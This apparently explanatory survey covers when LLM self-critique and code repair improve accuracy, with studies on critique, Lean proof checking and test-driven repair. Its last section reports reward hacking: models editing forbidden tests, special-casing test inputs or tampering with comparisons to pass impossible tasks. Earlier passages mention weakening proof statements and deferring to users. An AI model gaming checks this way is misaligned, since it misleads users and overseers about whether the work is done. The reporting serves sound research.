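If revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones, it improves a model's accuracy when that accuracy starts below 75% and reduces it when it starts above. This threshold is only a rough guide, since a stronger model will usually fix and break answers at different rates.

A model that discarded every answer and solved each problem again would fix many mistakes, but on average it would also replace as many right answers with wrong ones, so its expected accuracy would stay the same. A self-critique loop has to do better than this to show that the model can tell at all which answers need changing.

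A model can lose accuracy when challenged even if it is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had a simulated user challenge the answers of ten models on seven classification tasks. This happened to all ten, whose accuracy fell by 17% on average. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of nearly three to one. But its average starting accuracy was 88.4%, so it needed a ratio of at least 7.6 to one to avoid losing accuracy, and it lost 6.4 percentage points.

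Some of that loss probably came from deference to the user. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the user only asked whether the model was sure, and by 22.9 points when the user also disagreed, though neither message contained any evidence about the answer.

Laban and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, on synthetic conversations of this kind, which reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't by itself show that the model became better at recognising its mistakes, because a model could achieve it just by changing its answers less often.

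### Answer keys and majority votes

Early evidence for self-correction in mathematics looked much better than this, mainly because experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments in 2023 with and without the answer key, allowing up to two rounds of critique and revision.

| Model and questions | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides |
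|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, b is zero and accuracy cannot fall, so even a random guess can replace a wrong answer without risk. This matters most for the common-sense questions, which have five options each. Suppose a model is told its first choice was wrong and guesses at random among the remaining options, without repeats. It will find the right answer within two rounds half of the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3). That alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, so elimination could account for most of its gain.

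Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of those options. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

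GPT-4's mathematics result shows how little a strong model can gain from self-correction. It began with 191 of 200 answers right and finished with 178. Even if it had fixed all nine of its original mistakes, changing ten right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its score.

The wording of the critique request affected the size of the loss. With three wordings, Llama 2's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58.0% after one round of self-correction. None of the wordings tested improved accuracy, though a better one might have.

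Huang and colleagues also compared majority voting over independent answers with debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question and then revise their answers after reading one another's. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and voting 85.3%. A second round of debate, which brought the total to nine responses, did not improve accuracy (83.0%), while voting with nine responses reached 88.2%.

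Nine votes without an answer key did better than self-correction with an answer key (84.3%). The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5 and nine votes take more model calls than two rounds of self-correction. Still, voting, which involves no criticism, could produce much of the apparent gain from self-correction.

Voting among answers has the same limit as voting among a judge's verdicts. More samples reduce random error but may leave a shared systematic error unchanged, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. A critic that didn't make the same error could in principle catch it.

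*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024) tested the effect of critiques more directly. GPT-3.5 wrote four candidate answers to each question, criticised each one, and then wrote a final answer using the candidates and critiques. In the control, the model had the same number of candidates but no critiques, so the extra candidates can't explain differences between the two conditions. On questions that require combining several facts, final answers were right 80.8% of the time without critiques and 76.2% with them. On questions that invite common misconceptions, critiques raised a measure of similarity to the reference answers from 60.7 to 72.8.

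Critiques helped most when few of the candidates were right. Li and colleagues added artificial wrong candidates to cover a wider range of proportions, and found that critiques stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. Part of the reason is that there is less to fix when most candidates are right. But the threshold also rose with difficulty, so a single break-even accuracy won't apply to every question in a set.

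These are old models. Cai and colleagues note that these failures occurred with particular models, prompts and tasks, and don't show that language models are always unable to correct themselves.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A failed revision can mean that the model didn't find the mistake or that it couldn't repair it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) measured the two abilities separately. Its dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five, human annotators marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. For the fifth, which involves matching brackets, a program did most of the marking.

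Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or confirm that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely by task. When it reasoned about each step separately, it was right on 90.7% of the object-tracking solutions and only 10.3% of the logical deductions.

Checking each step separately also produced more false alarms on solutions with no errors. Tyen and colleagues think this is because every extra check is another chance to flag something. Repeated attacks accumulate a judge's false positives in the same way. A more thorough critic can therefore put more correct answers at risk.

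For the repair test, the researchers cut each faulty solution off just before the first wrong step and had PaLM 2 continue from there. They sampled up to eight replacements until they got a step that differed from the original. PaLM 2 received no critique, and the prompt did not indicate that a mistake had occurred. The only help was restarting from the right place, so this was closer to a well-placed retry than to revision based on criticism. As a control, the researchers restarted solutions from random places.

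| Task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even accuracy | Break-even with random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 68% | 43% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 87% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 76% | 62% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 73% | 24% |

The first two columns of figures are the study's results for restarts at the true mistake, and the break-even figures are calculated as r / (r + b). Knowing the mistake's location made revision worthwhile over a wider range of starting accuracies on every task. Random restarts also fixed a fair number of answers, so part of the benefit came from trying again.

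Tyen and colleagues illustrate the break-even rule with the object-tracking rates. At those rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic. The procedure changed a right answer only if the solution behind it contained a faulty step, which was common in the study: at least 39 of the 45 right answers in logical deduction came from flawed solutions. A model with 99% accuracy would presumably reach far fewer of its right answers through flawed solutions, so a perfect error finder would leave most of its solutions unchanged. The breaking rates are also imprecise, since the figure for object tracking is based on only three broken answers.

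In practice, a model isn't told where its mistake is, so Tyen and colleagues trained a small classifier to find it, using four of the five tasks for training and the remaining one for testing. The classifier did better than a much larger model prompted with a few worked examples on four of the five tasks, but its best score was only 37.7%. They estimate that an error finder needs to be right about 60% to 70% of the time for this kind of repair to be effective.

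Newer models are better at finding errors in easy material. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models, each of which read a whole solution in one pass and looked for its first error. They located 46% to 81% of errors in school mathematics, but only 12% to 45% in medical reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that a wrong step often looks plausible until a later step goes wrong. A critic that stops at the first suspicious step may therefore lead the model to repair the wrong step.

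The models that found more errors sometimes raised many more false alarms. In school mathematics, DeepSeek V3.2 located 80.7% of errors but accepted only 79.3% of flawless solutions, while Qwen2.5 32B located 45.9% and accepted 98.5%. If each reviewed 100 solutions, 90 of them flawless, DeepSeek would flag about 19 flawless solutions and at most 10 faulty ones. Qwen would flag one or two flawless solutions and at least four faulty ones. Even though Qwen misses more than half of the errors, it might be the better critic for a loop, depending on how often the model that revises the solutions leaves a good one intact after a false alarm.

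Wang and colleagues' method compares each step with the steps before and after it, then tests possible sources of the error by rewriting them. It located 68% to 81% of the errors in school mathematics, a large improvement for Qwen but none for DeepSeek. In medical reasoning, three of the four models found more errors with this method than in a single pass, but three of the four accepted fewer flawless solutions. Finding more errors doesn't necessarily produce better answers, and the study did not measure accuracy after revision.

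### Tasks that are easy to check

Revision should work best where a model can check an answer more easily than it can find one. Stav and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on logic, reasoning puzzles, expert-level questions and word games. They compared five models, counting two versions of Gemini Pro as one. Self-correction without an answer key or other outside information improved the results, pooled across models, on every benchmark.

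The gains were very uneven, as a selection of the results shows. The last two columns give shares of all questions.

| Task and model | Before | After | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Logical formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Logical formulas, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
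| Multiple-choice reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Expert-level multiple choice, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |

The logical formulas are the satisfiability problems mentioned earlier. The model is told that a solution exists, and it can check a proposed one clause by clause. Self-correction removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and rarely made a right answer wrong.

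On multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy hardly changed only because it started with almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so the two kinds of change were about equal in number. At a starting accuracy of 80%, the same rates would have lowered accuracy to about 54%.

DeepSeek gained on the expert-level questions even though it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, because only 13.5% of its first answers were right. A user who already had a right answer would have been worse off asking for a revision. Gemini 3 Pro started at 84% on the reasoning questions and fixed wrong answers at about seven times the rate at which it broke right ones. It needed a ratio of just over five to break even, so it gained about a point.

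The study has no control with independent retries. All models ran with randomness set to zero, so repeating a prompt would normally have produced much the same answer, and Stav and colleagues leave sampling and majority voting to future work. For the logical formulas, though, the earlier equation for retries gives an upper limit. If every formula were equally difficult, two independent attempts by Mistral would include a right answer 57% of the time, and variation in difficulty would lower that figure. Mistral's loop, which also made two calls, reached 65%.

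This suggests that Mistral was repairing its answers rather than just trying again. The evidence is weaker for the other models, because two attempts could in theory have done slightly better than their loops if something always picked the right one. Two calls may also use different amounts of computation, since a model that checks every clause may write much more than one that only proposes an answer. With some randomness, first attempts might also have succeeded more or less often than they did here.

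The prompts may also account for some of the gains. For the logical formulas, the first prompt only asks the model to analyse and solve the formula, while the revision prompt explains how to check each clause. For open-ended puzzles, the first prompt asks for an exact short answer, and the later ones ask for a critique and then a new solution with reasoning. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts contained no new facts about the problem, but a prompt can help without adding facts. Some of the improvement might have appeared in the first answer if the first prompt had asked for the same checking or reasoning. Huang and colleagues found a similar flaw in earlier work.

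To examine the role of checking, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it was to verify answers in 23 types of reasoning puzzle. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from self-correction, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Ratings of how much reasoning a puzzle required had a correlation of 0.54 with the gain. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with it (0.05), so the result doesn't simply reflect some puzzles leaving more room for improvement.

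There were clear exceptions. Matching brackets had the highest rating for ease of checking but gained only 3.1 percentage points. Logic-grid puzzles were in the lower half of the ratings and gained the most, at 16.2 points. The correlation between ease of checking and gain was also weak for two of the five models, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral. Self-correction seems more promising when answers are easy to check, but ease of checking doesn't predict the result for a given task or model very well.

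Revising an answer can make it worse when there is no clear test of it, as in the word game Codenames. One player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had the chance to reconsider its clue, it replaced the clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved by between 3% and 9%, so revision can also help in this game.

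Strong models may also gain less from a separate critique because they already correct themselves while working towards the first answer. Stav and colleagues offer this as one explanation for Gemini Pro's small gains. If so, a small gain from an added loop does not mean that the model is poor at self-correction, since the score before the loop already reflects some of that ability.

### Sound verifiers and proof checkers

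A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. If a loop stops at the first answer that a sound verifier accepts, any answer it returns as verified is right, and no later revision can break it. An answer key is sound, but users seldom have one. In planning, a program can instead simulate a proposed sequence of actions and check that each one is possible and that the last one reaches the goal.

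Stechly and colleagues studied this difference in planning and other formal puzzles. Performance fell when models criticised their own solutions and improved when a sound external verifier checked them. Much of the improvement remained when the model was only asked to try again after a rejection, without a detailed critique. In those experiments, the verifier evidently helped mainly by determining when to stop.

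For mathematical proofs, the corresponding tool is a proof checker. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows. This check doesn't require knowing in advance whether the theorem is true.

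A checker like this can be part of a self-critique loop in which the model writes a proof, Lean reports where it fails, and the model revises that part and tries again. This gives the model the kind of information that models in the Tyen study lacked, although the line that fails may not be where the proof first went wrong. It also gives the loop a reliable stopping rule. By contrast, a model that graded its own school mathematics in Zhou's experiment kept accepting most of its wrong answers.

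A proof checker can also be used after the self-critique loop has finished. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of ten results for which people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote formal versions afterwards. A formal proof produced at this stage is strong evidence that the result is right, but it provides little evidence about whether the model found its own mistakes along the way or whether a critique played any part.

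In October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger set of results, only some of which had formal proofs. The release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and promised to add more formal proofs over time.

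OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error a day after releasing them in a batch of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics.

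This is what one would expect if proof checkers catch such errors, but it is weak evidence on its own. The three withdrawals stem from one mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a mistake in a random manuscript would more likely than not have fallen in that group. The better reason to trust the checker is how it works. A sign error that invalidates a step would stop Lean from accepting a complete formal version of the proof, unless a bug in Lean let it through. Such a bug is unlikely, but Lean has had at least one.

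However, Lean code doesn't always cover the result that matters. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. It had published the code it had, some of which was incomplete.

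Even when the code does state a main theorem, the statement may be subtly wrong. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it, which would expose the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove might go unnoticed.

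An expert can usually spot such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. In Xena's view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

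A loop that has to satisfy a proof checker can still go wrong by proving a different theorem from the one its users wanted. This is a form of judge exploitation, and it is most likely when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, because the model can get its code accepted by making the statement easier. If a person sets the statement in advance and Lean checks the final proof against it, the model can no longer do this. The person still has to get the statement right, but only once, however many proofs the loop tries.

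## Self-repair in code with tests and execution

The usual external verifier for code is a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Tests are much easier to write than formal proofs, but they check a program only on the inputs someone thought to include.

### One round of repair

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the number of days in February for a given year. Its first version returns 29 if the year is divisible by 4 and 28 otherwise. It fails a test for 1900 because it returns 29 instead of 28.

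Running the test shows that the program is wrong and where it fails (for the year 1900). A crash would usually have given a line number too, but none of this explains the mistake. The model has to work out that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, and then fix the program. The computer runs the test again, and the loop stops if the program passes.

At least three revisions would pass:

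| Revision | 1900 (tested) | 2000 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return 28 if the year is 1900 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Return 28 for every year divisible by 100 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The same, except for years divisible by 400 | Right | Right | Right |

Only the last revision is correct, but the loop would stop at any of them. Researchers therefore score programs with hidden tests that the loop never runs. Even then, a hidden test for 2000 would miss the first faulty revision, and one for 2100 would miss the second.

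Running code is an outside check on what a program does, but when the model writes the test, the expected result still comes from the model and may be wrong. For example, February 1900 had 28 days, but a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year would write a test that expects 29. A program with the same error would pass that test, and a correct program would fail it.

### What running code adds for recent agents

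A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Most agents work by revision. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines the source code of nine agents and reports that six of them, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, only ever refine a single attempt.

For some strong agents, being able to run the code makes little difference. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in public software projects. A repair counts as successful if it passes the official tests, which the agent doesn't see. On two sets of 100 issues, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63% and 64% when it was told not to run tests, and 64% and 67% when it could run them freely. Codex with GPT-5.2 solved 74% and 73% without running tests, and 73% and 75% with them. On average, the agents solved 1.25 percentage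 points more issues when they could run tests, and Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when it was told not to.

These samples are too small to show that execution makes no difference. Only one of the four comparisons could rule out a gap of more than five points. The ban also relied on instructions and missing software, and Claude Code still tried to run tests on 18 issues in one set and 16 in the other. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands on one set, Claude Code solved 63% of the issues, four points less than with free access.

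Two findings explain why execution helped these two agents so little. Between 54% and 66% of their repairs involved a single edit, so there was often no revision for a test to guide. And when a repair failed the official tests, it had already passed the agent's own checks 81% to 100% of the time.

Memorization may also explain some of this. The issues and their fixes are public, and a model trained on a fix has less need for tests. Claude Code's repairs with and without execution were identical only 24% of the time, and Codex's only 1% of the time. This makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation, but a model could still reproduce the idea of a memorized fix in different code.

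Asking an agent to write more tests doesn't seem to help much either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of 500 issues while creating new test files for only 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and created test files for 83.6%. When instructed to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so for almost every issue and still solved 359, the same number as before, with 27 newly solved issues offsetting 27 that it no longer solved.

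Two other models received the opposite instruction, to write no new test files. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and used 49% fewer input tokens, while DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer and used 33% fewer input tokens. Neither drop in solved issues was statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a loss of about six percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so this experiment measures the value of writing new test files rather than the value of execution.

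The effect may be small partly because the test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Printing a value can help a model understand a program, but the model still has to judge whether the value is right.

### When the model writes the tests

An agent that misreads an issue can make the same mistake in its repair and its test, so that the faulty repair passes. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, tried to reduce this problem by having separate agents write the test and the repair. The first agent reads the issue and the faulty code and writes a test, without seeing any attempted repair. The system accepts the test only if the faulty code fails it. The second agent then writes a repair and can revise it up to five times using the test's output, but can't change the test. The loop ends as soon as a repair passes.

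The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified issues two repair agents solved with tests from different sources. A test counts as valid if the original faulty code fails it and the project's real fix passes it.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Solved by Qwen3.5-35B | Solved by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | – |
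| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| The benchmark's official tests | – | 69.4% | 89.7% |

Qwen did worse with its own tests than with none. It started with 61.2% of its repairs correct, so by the break-even rule for self-correction, it could improve only by fixing wrong repairs at more than 1.6 times the rate at which it broke correct ones. It evidently fell short of that ratio with its own tests. GPT-5.6 started at 81.5% and needed a ratio of more than 4.4, which it achieved with its own tests.

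The baseline is a single repair, so some of the gains could come from extra attempts, and Tao and colleagues say that the comparison isn't matched for computation. But extra attempts can't explain all of the gains, because Qwen's results ranged from 57.3% to 69.4% across the kinds of tests, even though it was allowed the same number of revisions with each. The last row uses a form of oracle feedback, because the official tests also determine the score. It shows what an agent can do with very good feedback, but it is not a held-out result.

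On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests covered too little. Each set of generated tests focuses on one behaviour, while the median SWE-bench Pro issue has three official tests for the requested change, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified.

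In Reflexion (2023), the model wrote up to six tests for each programming task. With this method, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. Both are sets of short Python tasks.

Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that passed faulty programs. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. This explains why the loop missed many errors, but not why the score fell, because a wrong program that passes a bad test would have been wrong without the loop too.

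The more likely cause is the opposite error, in which correct programs fail the model's tests. Of the MBPP programs that failed, 59% were correct, so the loop often had the model try to repair programs that didn't need it. The figure for HumanEval was also high, at 40%, but there the model apparently fixed more programs than it broke. Chance could also explain some of the three-point drop.

### Repair or a fresh program

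*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested whether an agent should repair a failed program or discard it and write another, which the results above don't show. It used small open-weight models on 378 short Python tasks. After a failure, the model had up to eight more tries under one of four conditions. It received the original task with no mention of the failure, its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, the failed program with the real test output, or the failed program and test output with an instruction to diagnose the fault first.

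| Model size | Single attempt | Fresh programs | Failed program, bare notice | Failed program, test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Whether self-repair appears to help depends on the baseline. When the smallest model repaired its code using test output, it scored 12.2 points higher than it did with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than it did by writing fresh programs.

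The bare notice acts as a placebo, and the real test output did not do significantly better at any size. This is surprising because the output gave the failing input and the correct result from the same tests that determined the score, which should, if anything, have favoured repair.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning the model stays too close to its failed program. When the model could see its previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh programs. Asking for a diagnosis reduced the copying somewhat but used at least 2.5 times as many tokens as starting afresh.

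Verma also found that seeing the failed program did less harm to better models. Across six configurations from two model families, the loss compared with the bare notice fell from 13.8 points for the weakest to 1.9 for the strongest. This is partly because weaker models have more failed programs to retry. As a share of the tasks each model initially failed, the loss was 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for the next and 7% for the strongest. The penalty therefore seems to shrink as models improve, but proportionally less than the loss in points does.

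*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) seems to contradict this. On HumanEval, up to five rounds of repair matched or beat five independent programs for three of four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. However, the models ran the repair loop with randomness set to zero and wrote the independent programs with randomness set high. A model's first program may well be better without the added randomness, which would give repair an advantage. The repair loop could also stop at its first success, while independent sampling produced five programs, so the token savings may have little to do with the quality of the repairs.

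The earlier study that did most to establish this comparison, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), found small differences in both directions. It counted each initial program and each repair as one sample, and compared the loop with the same number of fresh programs. When GPT-4 wrote ten initial programs and made one repair to each that failed, its success rate was 1.05 times that of fresh programs. When it wrote two and made up to ten repairs to each, the ratio was 0.97.

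Both methods used the same full set of tests to recognise a success, so selection can't explain the difference. The extra text in the explanations doesn't appear to account for it either, because Olausson and colleagues found a similar overall pattern when they counted tokens. They concluded that it's better to use most of the budget on varied first drafts, since one of them may be close enough to correct to be repaired. This fits Verma's account of anchoring and the attack experiments in which a bad first idea could spoil several turns.

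Repair should have a bigger advantage on long programs. Suppose a program has 20 independent parts, and the model gets each part right 90% of the time. A fresh program is entirely right only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and two fresh programs include a correct one 23% of the time. If tests identify the faulty parts and the model rewrites only those, each part has a 99% chance of being right, and the whole program has an 82% chance. The repair rewrites about two parts on average, while a second fresh program rewrites all 20. A short function may have only one part, in which case knowing where the fault lies saves almost nothing.

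Real faults are rarely this easy to isolate, but *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence from large tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Claude Code translated ten software projects from one form to another over five rounds, starting a new session each round but keeping the existing files. The share of hidden tests passed rose by an average of 11 percentage points from the first round to the last. The agent couldn't see the tests, so it couldn't tailor its code to them, but the experiment didn't compare this gain with the results of five translations from scratch.

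### Who explains the fault

Olausson and colleagues also kept the same model writing the repairs but changed the source of the fault explanations. This is the closest match in code to changing the critic in an attack loop. Repairs based on a stronger model's explanations outperformed both self-repair and generating fresh programs at every budget they tested. GPT-3.5, for example, gained little from its own explanations but did better with GPT-4's.

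They then asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4 wrote the repairs in every case.

| Difficulty of the task | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanation | With a person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4 could therefore repair many programs that it couldn't diagnose. Its explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers were also somewhat more likely to suggest a large change of approach, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

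This is good evidence that a model can revise its code when given informed feedback, but weaker evidence that it can improve by criticising itself. A stronger model or an experienced programmer may know how to solve the task, and their explanation can pass on part of the solution. Only two of the 80 human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so the model wasn't simply copying a finished answer, but a sentence naming the right algorithm can be just as useful.

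More recent results conflict on how much the explanation matters. On one repair task in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning*, a specific error report raised the pass rate from 14.3% to 46.9%, while generic and mismatched comments didn't help. On another, error reports gave erratic results, but a diagnosis of the root cause improved results in all five runs. Verma's models gained nothing measurable from test output across 378 tasks. Error messages may be more useful in larger programs than in short functions, where there is little code to search, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

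Which model served as critic made only a small difference in *A-ProS* (2026). Over three rounds of repair, the number of solved problems rose from 39 to 90 with DeepSeek-R1 as the critic, 87 with Llama and 85 with Codestral. Most of the gain was common to all three and could have come from the test results or the extra attempts.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared types of feedback over four rounds on 55 real software issues and found no detectable effect, but it warns that the experiment was too small to rule one out. For the weaker model, the ranking of the feedback types reversed under a stricter definition of success.

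Critique without execution has worked less well. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a small model trained partly on judging solutions. The model wrote ten programs for each problem, criticised each one 64 times, and chose the one it most often judged correct. This did not improve its results, so repeated critique evidently couldn't replace running the programs.

An experiment with Reflexion suggests that the test verdict and the written explanation are both necessary. On 50 hard Rust programming tasks, GPT-4 solved 30 in a single attempt. It solved 26 when it reflected on its programs without tests, 30 when it had tests but wrote no explanation, and 34 with both. Without tests, the model had no reliable reason to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. However, no score differed from the single-attempt score by more than four tasks, so the experiment illustrates the point rather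 than proving it.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

A loop that revises code until its tests pass can pass them without doing the task. For example, the first revision of the February function handles only the year 1900. In ordinary programs, this kind of shortcut can be hard to tell from a mistake.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task. One version changed a single expected result, so that a test might require a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. Another kept the original test and added one that required a different result for the same input. The instructions told the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were flawed. Any program that passed therefore violated the instructions, so a model that always followed them would score zero.

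GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks made impossible by altering one expected test result, and 54% of those made impossible by contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered result. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned special answers, changed how the program compared two values, or counted how often a function had run so that it could give different results for the same input.

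These figures show how a model may behave when its honest attempts keep failing, which is also when a repair loop runs longest. They come from 2025 models and don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists.

Allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the models' average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and their average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. A rising pass rate during a loop could therefore reflect better repairs, more shortcuts or both. Training may encourage such shortcuts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that, as a training run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training progressed, the model increasingly favored what it believed its grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted.

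Simple changes to the loop reduced the cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. If a loop can end only in a pass or another attempt, the model has no way to report that the test is wrong.

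Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. When the tests were read-only, the models could not edit them but could still write programs that recognised the test inputs. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks because they lost useful feedback.

A common compromise is to let the loop use some tests and keep others for the final score. This works only if the hidden tests cover behaviour that the visible ones miss, because tests can only detect faults in behaviour they exercise. If neither set of tests for the February function includes a year divisible by 100, the original faulty program will pass them all and the repair loop will never start.
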